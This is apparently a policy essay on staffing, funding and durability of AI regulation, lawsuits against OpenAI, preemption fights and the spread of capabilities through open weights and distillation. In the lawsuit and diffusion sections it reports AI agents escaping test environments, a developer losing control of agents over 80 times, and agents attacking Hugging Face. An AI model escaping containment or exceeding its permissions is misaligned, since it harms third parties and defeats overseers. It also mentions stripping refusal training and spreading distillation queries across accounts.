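These teams have one advantage over most regulators because they supervise very few companies. A food safety agency may have tens of thousands of kitchens to visit, but ten good engineers could get to know every large frontier developer in California.

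### Whether inspections change conduct

The best evidence that inspectors can reduce harm comes from workplace safety. California's safety regulator chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection at random, and *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that the regulator could have chosen but didn't. After an inspection, injury rates were 9.4% lower and injury costs 26% lower than in the comparison group. There was no sign that inspections reduced jobs or sales or put companies out of business.

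In Gujarat, by contrast, doubling the number of inspections did not significantly reduce pollution, apparently because inspections there seldom led to penalties. California's inspectors could issue a citation and require the employer to fix the hazard. The comparison suggests that inspections work when violations have consequences, although the two studies differ in too many ways to prove it.

AI regulators should not expect their inspections to match the 9.4% fall in workplace injuries. A workplace inspector can see an unguarded saw, the employer can fit a guard in a day, and insurance claims later show whether injuries fell. The catastrophes that AI laws are meant to prevent are rare or have never happened, so an AI regulator would have to track warning signs, such as how often agents escape their test environments and how long the developer takes to notice.

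For misinformation laws, a government's legal powers are a poor guide to its ability to use them. Abbas and colleagues coded more than 400 laws and policies and scored each one on its coverage and its powers, such as content removal orders, fines and imprisonment. The scores had almost no correlation with the World Bank's measure of government effectiveness (−0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship). That measure covers whole governments rather than the agencies that police misinformation, and the researchers did not test whether the laws reduced misinformation. They have yet to collect systematic data on regulators' staff and funding.

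One of their cases is more relevant to staffing. South Korean police made about 16 arrests for 793 reported sexual deepfake offences over three years. In the first nine months of 2024, they caught 387 suspects, against 812 reports. The legislature only strengthened the law that September, so the new law can't explain the increase. Public attention had grown, and the police had set up a dedicated task force. Either could have raised the number of arrests, but the case shows that the chance of getting caught can rise sharply while the penalty stays the same.

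### Paying for expertise

Governments cannot match the highest salaries in AI, and they don't have to, because some specialists will accept less money for public work, though there is a limit to how much less. A team of 160 people at $300,000 each would cost $48 million a year. The €190 million that Meta reportedly offered one researcher would fund that team for about four years. Higher pay usually requires an exemption from civil service scales, and it can cause resentment when an AI specialist earns twice as much as the official who supervises nuclear plants. Higher pay also does little to stop staff from leaving for a developer once they know how the regulator works.

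A levy on developers would spare taxpayers the cost of the regulator. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from the companies it licenses, and New York has put its AI office in a department that already charges banks and insurers for supervising them. A levy of 0.1% of turnover would raise $50 million from Marlow alone, five times CAISI's budget.

How much a levy raises depends partly on whether it is based on profit or sales. The EU caps the fee that large online platforms pay for supervision at 0.05% of their worldwide net income. A similar fee would raise nothing from an AI developer that made a loss, however large its sales. Levies can also make a regulator dependent on the industry, especially if companies negotiate the amount or can threaten to move elsewhere. Legislators can reduce this danger by fixing the rate in law and setting the regulator's budget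 separately, so that the regulator doesn't lose funding when it offends a company.

A regulator can also borrow experts from universities, other agencies or companies. The EU's scientific panel of 60 independent experts can alert the AI Office to a systemic risk, and the office can appoint panel members to evaluate a model. This gives the EU access to people it could not hire full time. But part-time experts have other work, and they take much of what they learned with them when they leave. Engineers on loan from a developer know the most about current models, but they may own shares in the company or hope to return to it. A regulator can keep them off cases involving their employer, but the industry has so few companies that cases involving the employer's rivals also raise conflicts of interest.

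### Using AI to comply and to supervise

AI could reduce the skilled work that regulation requires. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, expect future models to run safety tests, compile transparency reports, watch for incidents and notify regulators cheaply. The two writers generally disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, but they agree that cheaper compliance would make the choice easier. By one estimate they cite, the average firm spends 1.34% of its labour costs on regulatory tasks, and automating them would help small companies most.

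O'Keefe and Frazier propose "automatability triggers", under which a law would take effect only once AI could do enough of the compliance work to bring its cost below a set level. Legislators could then pass a rule early without burdening companies too soon. But a model could become dangerous before AI can do enough of this work, and so before the law takes effect. Companies would also have a reason to argue that the tools were not ready, so someone independent would have to decide when the law should start.

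Cheaper compliance also helps deterrence, because it reduces what a company saves by breaking the rule. If automated testing cut Marlow's gain from $100 million to $20 million, a 1.3% chance of the maximum EU fine would be enough to deter it. However, AI reduces the cost of producing documents more reliably than the cost of waiting. If Marlow gains mainly by releasing the model three months early, automation hardly changes that gain. AI could also make symbolic compliance cheaper, by helping a company produce a longer and more convincing safety report without changing the safeguard.

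Regulators could use AI to read those reports. A small team could search millions of log entries for escapes from test environments, or compare a developer's latest risk assessment with all its earlier statements. But the model may come from the company under investigation, as happened when METR used an OpenAI model to study OpenAI's agents. Regulators could reduce the risk by using models from several developers and by planting known violations in the records to see whether the models find them. Officials would still have to check the findings and defend them in court.

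### Regulatory capture

A regulator with money and experts can still fail if it comes to serve the industry it supervises, which economists call regulatory capture. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often shape regulation for their own benefit, since each company has much at stake and the average citizen has little. Capture affects how officials apply an existing law, so it differs from lobbying legislators, which weakened SB 53 before it passed, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025).

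Regulatory capture rarely requires bribery. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work for the 737 MAX, partly because Boeing had the people who understood the aircraft. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. AI regulators similarly depend on developers for information and access, and officials who want a better-paid job in the field will probably apply to a company they regulate.

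Outsiders can look for several warning signs:

- Journalists or researchers keep finding violations that the regulator missed.
- Most cases end in settlements on terms that the company proposed.
- Companies know about nearly every inspection in advance.
- Official guidance repeats the wording of industry submissions, and officials seldom meet anyone else.

An understaffed regulator may show some of the same signs, since it also misses violations and settles cases it lacks the resources to fight. One way to tell the difference is to see whether officials become stricter when the budget grows. If they are still lenient with the companies, lack of staff was not the main problem.

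Legislators can require officials to wait before joining a company they supervised, and to publish a record of their meetings. But some good engineers will refuse a government job that shuts them out of their profession for two years afterwards. A ban on hiring from developers would be worse, as it would leave the regulator with few people who had ever trained a frontier model. Legislators can also let more than one authority act, so that a company gains less by winning over any one of them.

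### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can use laws other than SB 53 against AI companies. His office opened an inquiry into OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face, which state emergency officials thought fell outside SB 53's reporting duty. It served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November 2026, Bonta sued the company in San Francisco under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, and its public nuisance law, which covers conduct that endangers or obstructs a whole community. Both laws apply regardless of how much computing a model used or how many people it hurt.

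In the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and broke its internal policies while assuring the public that it had strong safeguards. The complaint also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

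No court has ruled on these allegations yet. OpenAI's spokesperson said that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The company also said it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. Bonta disputes this, saying that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to describe in detail all the incidents it knew about.

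The total penalty depends on how the court counts violations. California is seeking $2,500 per violation, according to Digital Compliance Bureau's *California v. OpenAI*, a post on a compliance company's blog. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be only $200,000, but it could instead count each time the company made a misleading statement to the public. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. At $2,500 each, 40,000 violations would cancel out Marlow's $100 million gain, and a company with millions of users could reach that number.

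Bonta is also asking for an order to make OpenAI stop the risky conduct. SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines, and such an order could change how OpenAI tests its models more than any fine the law allows.

Florida had already turned to older law in June, when it sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the safety of ChatGPT's users. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists claims including negligence and deceptive trade practices, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The Florida Attorney General's Office also wants the court to hold Altman personally liable. Personal liability would fall on someone who can stop a release, whereas shareholders bear most of the cost of a corporate fine. It could also make executives reluctant to put safety concerns in writing.

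Older laws have drawbacks for supervising AI. Judges apply them after the fact, case by case, and a developer can't easily tell in advance what counts as an adequate test environment. These laws also don't require anyone to evaluate a model or report a near miss. And when a case rests on misleading statements, other companies may respond by promising less. SB 53 limits this last problem by requiring large developers to publish what they will do about catastrophic risks. If a developer doesn't follow its published framework, an attorney general can use the framework as evidence.

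## Whether rules can hold indefinitely

A regulator with good engineers and large fines may get every developer to comply this year, but it has to do so again every year that dangerous models exist. The cryptographer Martin Hellman raised a similar problem about nuclear deterrence in *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008), and much of his reasoning applies to AI.

### How a small yearly chance adds up

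The argument assumes that some failures would be irreversible. Every system of regulation has some chance of such a failure each year, and if that chance stays constant, the total risk grows over time. A society can therefore stay safe in the long run only if the yearly chance keeps falling.

"Failure" here means an event that a society cannot undo, such as an engineered pandemic that kills much of the population, or the escape of a model that nobody can shut down. A regulator can correct far lesser failures, such as a late report or an unpaid fine. The American state laws set a much lower threshold for catastrophe, and a country can recover from a disaster that only just meets it and change its rules afterwards.

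If the chance of failure is *p* each year, the chance of getting through one year without a failure is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one failure in *n* years is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Yearly chance of failure | Within 10 years | Within 50 years | Within 100 years | Within 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, constant | 9.6% | 39.5% | 63.4% | 99.3% |
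| 0.1%, constant | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% | 39.4% |
| Starts at 1%, halves every decade | 9.6% | 17.7% | 18.2% | 18.2% |

If the chance of failure stays at 1% a year, the total chance is about 40% over 50 years and 63% over a century. If it instead starts at 1% a year and halves every decade, each decade adds less than half as much risk as the one before, and the total never rises above about 18%. More than half of that risk falls in the first ten years, which is a reason to get early enforcement right.

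These rates are illustrations. Nobody has measured the yearly chance that AI regulation fails irreversibly, and it could be much higher or lower than 1%.

The formula also assumes that the chance of failure is the same each year and independent of earlier years. But a regulator keeps mostly the same staff, statute and unnoticed flaws from one year to the next. Suppose experts think a system is equally likely to be sound, with no chance of failing, or flawed, with a 2% chance of failing each year. The chance of failure in the first year is still 1%, but over a century it is 43% instead of 63%, because a sound system never fails. Fifty years without a failure would also raise the probability that the system is sound from 50% to 73%.

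What happens in one year can also raise the chance of failure in later years. A government may cut the regulator's budget because nothing has gone wrong for a long time, which makes failure more likely just as people stop worrying about it. A near miss can lower the chance of failure if it frightens people into making repairs.

### Aviation: learning from each accident

Civil aviation looks like a counterexample, because it has become steadily safer under regulation for half a century. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024) estimated in *Airline Safety* that a passenger's chance of dying on a commercial flight fell from about 1 in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. The risk roughly halved every decade, as in the last row of the table.

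Regulators and airlines achieved this largely by learning from accidents. Investigators recover the flight recorders and work out what went wrong. In the United States, they belong to an agency separate from the aviation regulator and can criticise it. The regulator can then order every airline to fix the same part or change the same procedure. Pilots can also report their own mistakes to NASA in confidence, usually without penalty if the mistake was unintentional.

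All this depends on crashes being frequent enough to learn from and small enough for the rest of the industry to survive. After the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, regulators could ground the aircraft worldwide while Boeing redesigned it. Nobody could do the equivalent after an irreversible AI failure, so AI regulators would have to learn from near misses such as the attack on Hugging Face. That works only if developers share the details and the lessons apply to later models. Frontier developers often replace a model within a year, whereas an aircraft type can fly for decades with much the same design.

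The aviation figures also measure risk per flight. Passenger numbers grew roughly tenfold between the early 1970s and 2019, so yearly deaths fell much less than the risk to each passenger. Similarly, each AI model could become safer while the yearly chance of a catastrophe stayed the same or rose, because more models were doing more things.

### Ozone: removing the motive to cheat

In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to cut production of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and they enforced the cuts through national rules. Every country in the United Nations eventually joined. Production of the main chemicals, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), has almost ended, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

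The arrival of substitutes decided this case. Chemical companies developed other refrigerants and propellants that did nearly the same job at a tolerable price, so most manufacturers soon had little to gain by breaking the rules. A few still broke them. In 2018, atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, where some factories had used CFC-11 to make insulating foam because it was cheaper. The cheating was limited, and emissions fell again after air samples taken thousands of kilometres away exposed it.

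AI has no equivalent yet of the new refrigerants that helped the ozone agreement. A hospital that wants its own network tested needs a model that is good at finding security flaws, and an attacker wants the same model. A safeguard that added no expense and did not reduce performance would fill that role. Until one exists, a developer can still gain time over its rivals by skipping safeguards, and the regulator has to keep deterring it year after year.

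### Nuclear weapons: a scarce ingredient and some luck

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Only nine countries have such weapons, although President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 by the 1970s. International inspections have helped, and so has the fear of retaliation. But for a regulator, the most important fact about a bomb is that it needs enriched uranium or plutonium. Both are hard to make, and the plants that make them are large, expensive and difficult to hide.

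There have been several near misses with nuclear weapons. In 1961, an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, one of which went through most of the steps needed to detonate. In 1983, a Soviet duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm.

Eighty-one years without nuclear war is weaker evidence of safety than it may appear. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% every year since 1945, there would still have been about a 44% chance of reaching 2026 without one. At 3% a year, the chance of avoiding war for that long would have been about 8%. The record makes very high yearly rates unlikely, but it is consistent with both a safe system and one that would probably fail within a century.

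Training a frontier model also takes a scarce ingredient, huge numbers of advanced chips, which governments can count. But a finished model, unlike plutonium, is a file that thieves can copy in hours, and other developers can usually reproduce its abilities more cheaply within a few years.

### Whether the argument proves too much

One objection is that no policy guarantees anything forever. Fire codes, central banks and constitutions all have some chance of failing each year, and people don't generally conclude that they are inadequate.

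The objection is right that the argument gives no reason to abandon regulation. If rules cut a constant yearly risk from 1% to 0.5%, the risk over a century falls from 63% to 39%. Rules also give researchers time to look for cheaper safeguards and the public time to prepare for attacks. The argument counts only against relying on rules that never improve.

Fire codes differ from AI rules because a city that burns can rebuild and write a better code, as London did after 1666. The table shows the cumulative chance of a single event that would leave no one able to try again, so it has little bearing on fires or bank runs.

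Critics can instead reject the first premise. Someone who thinks that even the worst AI disaster would leave most people and institutions intact should see AI regulation as more like aviation safety, where a society suffers harm from its mistakes and learns from them. The disagreement is then about how bad AI failures could get, which can't be settled by the arithmetic.

### How the 2023 order disappeared

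So far, the chance of failure has depended on flaws in technology and oversight. Politicians can also raise it by repealing a rule, postponing it or stopping others from enforcing it.

The executive order behind the proposed duty to report safety tests lasted less than fifteen months. President Biden signed it in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it on his first day in office in January 2025. He didn't need a vote in Congress, because one president's executive order can cancel another's. The reporting requirement was based on an older statute, but no law obliged the next administration to keep requiring reports.

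The federal government soon intervened in AI even after the order was removed. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. According to *Congress Should Do Something*, a LawAI commentary (Bullock, 2026), this meant in practice withdrawing the model from the public. Bullock takes no side on whether the decision was wise, but objects that officials improvised it under powers Congress had not designed for AI, with no due process for the company. Without standing rules, alarmed officials may still act, and they are then likely to act abruptly.

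### The EU's postponement

The EU passed a law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, that postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems such as hiring software. The Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026) shows that the member states adopted it on 29 June. The law took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to apply.

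Those duties now start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months late. The duties for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028, a year late. The same law bans two further uses of AI from 2 December 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

The official reason for the delay is that the technical standards and guidelines meant to show companies how to comply were not ready. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* describes a wish to make them available before the requirements begin. A company can hardly prove that its hiring software is accurate enough if nobody has settled how to measure accuracy. The delay is also part of a wider effort to simplify EU law. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* reports ten such packages since February 2025, on subjects from chemicals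 to food safety.

None of this weakened the rules for frontier models. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models started in August 2026, as scheduled. Christoph had pointed out while the proposal was being negotiated that this date did not depend on what happened to the high-risk duties.

The postponement may still affect how companies treat the next deadline. An employer that prepared its hiring software for August 2026 spent the money more than a year early, while a competitor lost nothing by waiting. If managers expect a deadline to move, they will put off the work, and then they can truthfully say that the industry isn't ready. Legislators can avoid part of this problem by setting the date only after the standards exist.

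### Federal attempts to displace state laws

In the United States, the main dispute is over preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump nevertheless declared in November that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*).

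The administration then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. An executive order of December 2025 directed the attorney general to create a task force to challenge those laws in court, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for certain broadband funds. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal rules could implicitly preempt a law like Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to preempt state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

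A state can retreat from a rule without losing in court, as Colorado did. It passed a broad AI Act in 2024, which Elon Musk's AI company xAI and the Justice Department challenged in court. In May 2026, before any judge had ruled, the governor signed a replacement that mainly requires companies to notify people. EPIC said the new law dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may not have caused the change, since Colorado's legislature had already begun to reconsider the original law.

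### The Great American AI Act

In June 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would stop states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. In return, it would create federal duties much like those in California, New York and Illinois.

Its supporters argue that companies can't sensibly follow fifty sets of rules. In the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), the Republican Erin Houchin warns that a patchwork of state laws would help China while doing little for consumers. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls such a patchwork costly, confusing and self-defeating, citing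 experience with other digital technologies.

Only three states have laws on frontier models, and all three follow nearly the same template, so the patchwork is still quite small. The complaint about it will carry more weight if other states adopt different thresholds, deadlines and audits.

A better argument for the draft is that the federal government can do things that states can't. Bullock expects that any really demanding regulation of AI will have to be federal, because it will involve national security and require more expertise than a state can assemble. The draft would authorise $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, about ten times its present budget, and turn it into something close to a regulator.

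It would also let the Commerce Department set a minimum quality for safety frameworks. Bullock gives the example of xAI, which complies with California's law by publishing a framework that describes its safety practices only in cursory, general terms. California has no realistic way to demand a better one.

The draft's audits would also go further than Illinois's. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a large developer would need an audit every six months from a federally licensed organisation, which would judge whether the developer's safeguards were adequate as well as whether it had complied. But Bullock noticed that a developer that hired an auditor and opened its files might not have to act on the auditor's criticisms.

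Despite all this, Bullock concluded that the draft would do more harm than good as written, because of how much it would preempt. The draft defines "development" to include training a model and deciding whether it is safe enough to deploy. It would not preempt general laws or laws about how people use AI after release, but many laws affect both development and use. A rule that chatbots must not encourage children to harm themselves seems to be about use, yet a company might have to train the model differently to follow it.

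Judges tend to look at what a state law does as well as what it is called. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court held that federal law preempted a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban effectively regulated slaughterhouses, which states may not do. By similar reasoning, Bullock expects the draft to preempt parts of laws in Texas and Colorado that have little to do with catastrophic risk.

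Bullock worries more about the loss of future laws. States have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws, and those of 2025 and 2026 were meant as a start. A three-year bar could last through several generations of frontier models, and Congress might never update the federal rules. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, said in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

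### A narrower bill

In July, the sponsors introduced the frontier-model part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes narrower preemption. States could not impose new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reports, but they could keep laws that protect minors or govern how people use AI. This is close to the exchange Bullock had wanted, in which Congress replaces state frontier laws with federal duties on the same subjects. But the summary gives no end date for the preemption, so in that respect it is harsher than the three-year draft.

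The bill would also give the Commerce Secretary a lawful way to handle a case like Fable 5. The secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the company could challenge either in court. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds.

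In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed the bill as in committee. It will lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and Democrats will control both chambers of the next one, according to Smith's *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026). Broadband Breakfast reports that in November Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which states could keep any law more protective than the federal one. That would answer Haworth's objection, but it would also lead to legal disputes, because a state law that requires faster reports of fewer kinds of incident is more protective in one way and less protective in another.

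The outcome matters most to California, where legislators have just proposed putting independent evaluators inside frontier developers. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) notes that the original draft could conflict with some of the state's new proposals for testing and controlling AI development.

### Making rules harder to weaken

A rule written into statute has some protection, since repealing it takes a vote. Legislators can also add a review clause, which requires the rule to be reconsidered at fixed times. California reviews its definitions every year, and the Great American AI Act would require a similar review from 2028. Reviews keep a rule from going out of date, but each one also gives lobbyists another chance to weaken it.

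If nobody acts on a review, a law with a sunset clause expires. In the autumn of 2025, an American law that protected companies when they shared information about cyberattacks lapsed for several weeks because Congress had not renewed it in time, though few people had wanted it to end. Safety duties should therefore continue unless legislators vote to end them. An expiry date is useful on a provision that restrains regulators, such as the three-year preemption, because Congress would have to vote again to keep states from regulating.

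Officials who review a rule should also be able to either tighten or loosen it. According to its summary, the FRONTIER Act would let officials raise the thresholds of computing, revenue and spending above which its duties apply, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. Without that power, if developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing, officials would have to go back to Congress to bring those models under the law.

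A government can also weaken a rule by underfunding the regulator. The Great American AI Act only authorises the $100 million, and Congress would still have to provide the money each year. A levy on developers or a budget fixed for several years is harder to cut quietly. But independent funding does not protect a regulator from its own leaders. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve instead of the yearly budget. In 2025, its acting director declined to draw new funds, and Congress then cut the maximum it could draw by almost half.

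Overlapping jurisdictions provide a backup when one regulator neglects its duties. Suppose a federal regulator has a one-in-five chance of doing so during a presidential term, and a state regulator has an independent one-in-five chance. Both would neglect their duties in one term out of 25, compared with one in five if federal law fully preempted state law. The FRONTIER Act keeps some of this protection by letting state attorneys general enforce the federal duties. The drawback is that companies may have to answer the same questions twice, as OpenAI did when both California and the European Commission asked about its escaped agents.

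A second regulator is a much weaker backup if it misses the same problems as the first. The three states use the same definition of a critical safety incident, so an attack that doesn't have to be reported in one state probably doesn't have to be reported in the other two.

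## How fast capabilities spread beyond regulated developers

A rule on frontier developers will control any particular capability only for a time, even if no legislature ever weakens the rule. When a dangerous ability first appears, two or three companies may have it, and a regulator can supervise them all. A few years later, hundreds of organisations may be able to train a model with the same ability, and anyone may be able to download one. This spread, known as diffusion, let the attackers in the earlier example get around Calder's repaired safeguard.

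Capabilities spread when companies publish the weights of their models, when developers train on the outputs of a rival's model, and when someone steals weights. Capabilities would spread even if every company kept its secrets, because training keeps getting cheaper.

### Catching up and staying ahead

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) attributes the falling cost of training to better hardware, which lets a dollar buy more operations, and better algorithms, which get more performance out of each operation. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 by 2021.

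*Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) names two effects of these improvements. The access effect is that more people can afford a given level of performance. The performance effect is that anyone who keeps spending the same amount gets a better model. A company that spends $1 billion therefore stays ahead of a laboratory that spends $1 million, even though the laboratory can now build what the company built some years ago.

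A rule that covers the biggest spenders will usually keep covering the newest capabilities, because they tend to reach them first, but it gradually loses control of each older capability. The policy researcher Helen Toner calls the first kind of capability a "frontier target" and the second a "fixed-capability target" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. A government can watch the largest training runs to learn how close companies are to human-level AI, but to stop novices from engineering smallpox, it has to control a fixed level of ability that more people can reach every year.

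Toner compares this to a world in which bombs needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University notes that controlling nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and some military confrontation, even though uranium is scarce.

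### From $1 billion to $1 million

If the cost of matching a capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, it will drop from $1 billion to $1 million in log(1,000) ÷ log(*r*) years. That is 6.3 years if the cost falls threefold each year and three years if it falls tenfold.

Measured rates for training are nearer to threefold a year. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) estimates that each year better algorithms make each operation 2.8 times more effective and better hardware makes it 1.4 times cheaper. Together they cut the cost about 3.9-fold a year, so the fall from $1 billion to $1 million takes about five years. The image classifier became cheaper at almost the same rate, 3.8-fold a year. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price, a fall of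 about 3.2-fold a year.

Some recent models have caught up with much less computing than these rates imply. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) combines many tests into one index of ability. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2026, scored 148 on that index, while xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, scored 147. In the paper's data, Kimi's training took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations and Grok's took 5 × 10²⁶, about 86 times as many. The Grok figure is speculative, and xAI may have used its chips inefficiently, since OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 with an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵. Even so, Kimi's training computation was below the European threshold, and it matched a model above the American one.

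The price of running a model has fallen faster than the cost of training one. The lowest estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite is a ninefold fall each year for a given level of ability. At that rate, an attack that costs $1,000 in computing today would cost about $111 after one year and $12 after two.

### Published weights

When a company publishes a model's weights, other people get the capability without paying for any of the training, and the company can't take the weights back. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, explains that the developer of a closed model can monitor its users, ban some of them and repair safeguards as people find ways around them. Once the weights are public, users can run copies on private computers and can often remove the model's training to refuse harmful requests.

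Publishing weights also has benefits. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patients' data to anyone, and researchers can study how the model works. Defenders use these models too, and The Decoder reports that Hugging Face relied on them to fend off the attack by OpenAI's agents.

How long a capability stays with the leading companies depends largely on how far behind the best open-weight models are. Researchers measured this several times in 2026. Edwards and Emberson, of the research organisation Epoch AI, compared the best open-weight model on each day from January to May with the record of the best closed models. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) made a similar comparison for hacking. CAISI, the American testing centre, assessed the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 in five fields, using some questions that developers could not have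 seen. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a general index of ability to estimate how far behind the latest open-weight models were.

| Measured by | Ability | Time of measurement | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson | General | January–May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | General (DeepSeek V4) | May 2026 | About 8 months |
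| AISI | Hacking | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Lee and Barry | Hacking | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | General | 3 December 2026 | 3 months (Kimi K3.1 Pro); 6 months (Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model) |

The lag shows no clear trend. AISI found that the lag for hacking had narrowed after holding at 6–10 months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's average lag for general ability rose from three months in its October 2025 study to four months in its May 2026 study.

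Estimates differ partly because they use different tests. Developers can tune their models to do well on public tests, and open-weight developers may do this more. *How far behind are open models?* analysed 17 benchmarks, or standard tests, and found a lag of 4–6 months on public benchmarks and 8–10 months on private ones. Estimates also depend on what counts as catching up. Edwards and Emberson counted an open-weight model as having caught up if the closed model's lead was not statistically significant. When they required the open-weight model to score strictly higher, their estimate of the average lag rose from four months to six.

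All these comparisons start from the day a closed model became available to the public or to testers. Companies may have had the same ability months earlier in models they kept to themselves, so the time from first appearance to open release may be longer than the table shows.

### From data centres to home computers

Some open-weight models are too large for people to run at home. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, almost 90 times the memory of a 32-gigabyte graphics card. Most people who use such a model rent computers from a cloud company, which could in principle notice what they are doing.

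Smaller models remove even that check. An August 2025 Epoch AI study, listed in *Open-weight models*, found that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match the frontier within a year. A capability that first appears in a closed model in December 2026 could therefore be available on a home computer by December 2027.

Renting an open-weight model is already cheap. On hacking tasks that both models could solve every time, AISI found that the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 a task, about a forty-fifth of the $12.50 for Anthropic's Opus 4.5, an earlier closed model.

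### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions, collects its answers and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. This can take far less computing power than discovering the same skills by trial and error. In January 2025, for example, DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most written by its large R1 model, to train six much smaller models, and published all six models' weights.

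A company can also distil a competitor's model without permission, through ordinary customer accounts. The competitor can ban customers who send suspicious numbers of questions, and it can hide the model's reasoning so that customers see only final answers. But if the company needs 800,000 answers, it could send 80 questions from each of 10,000 accounts, which would look much like normal use. Distillation can also make a capable model look small to a regulator, because counts of the computing used in training usually leave out what was used to run the stronger model.

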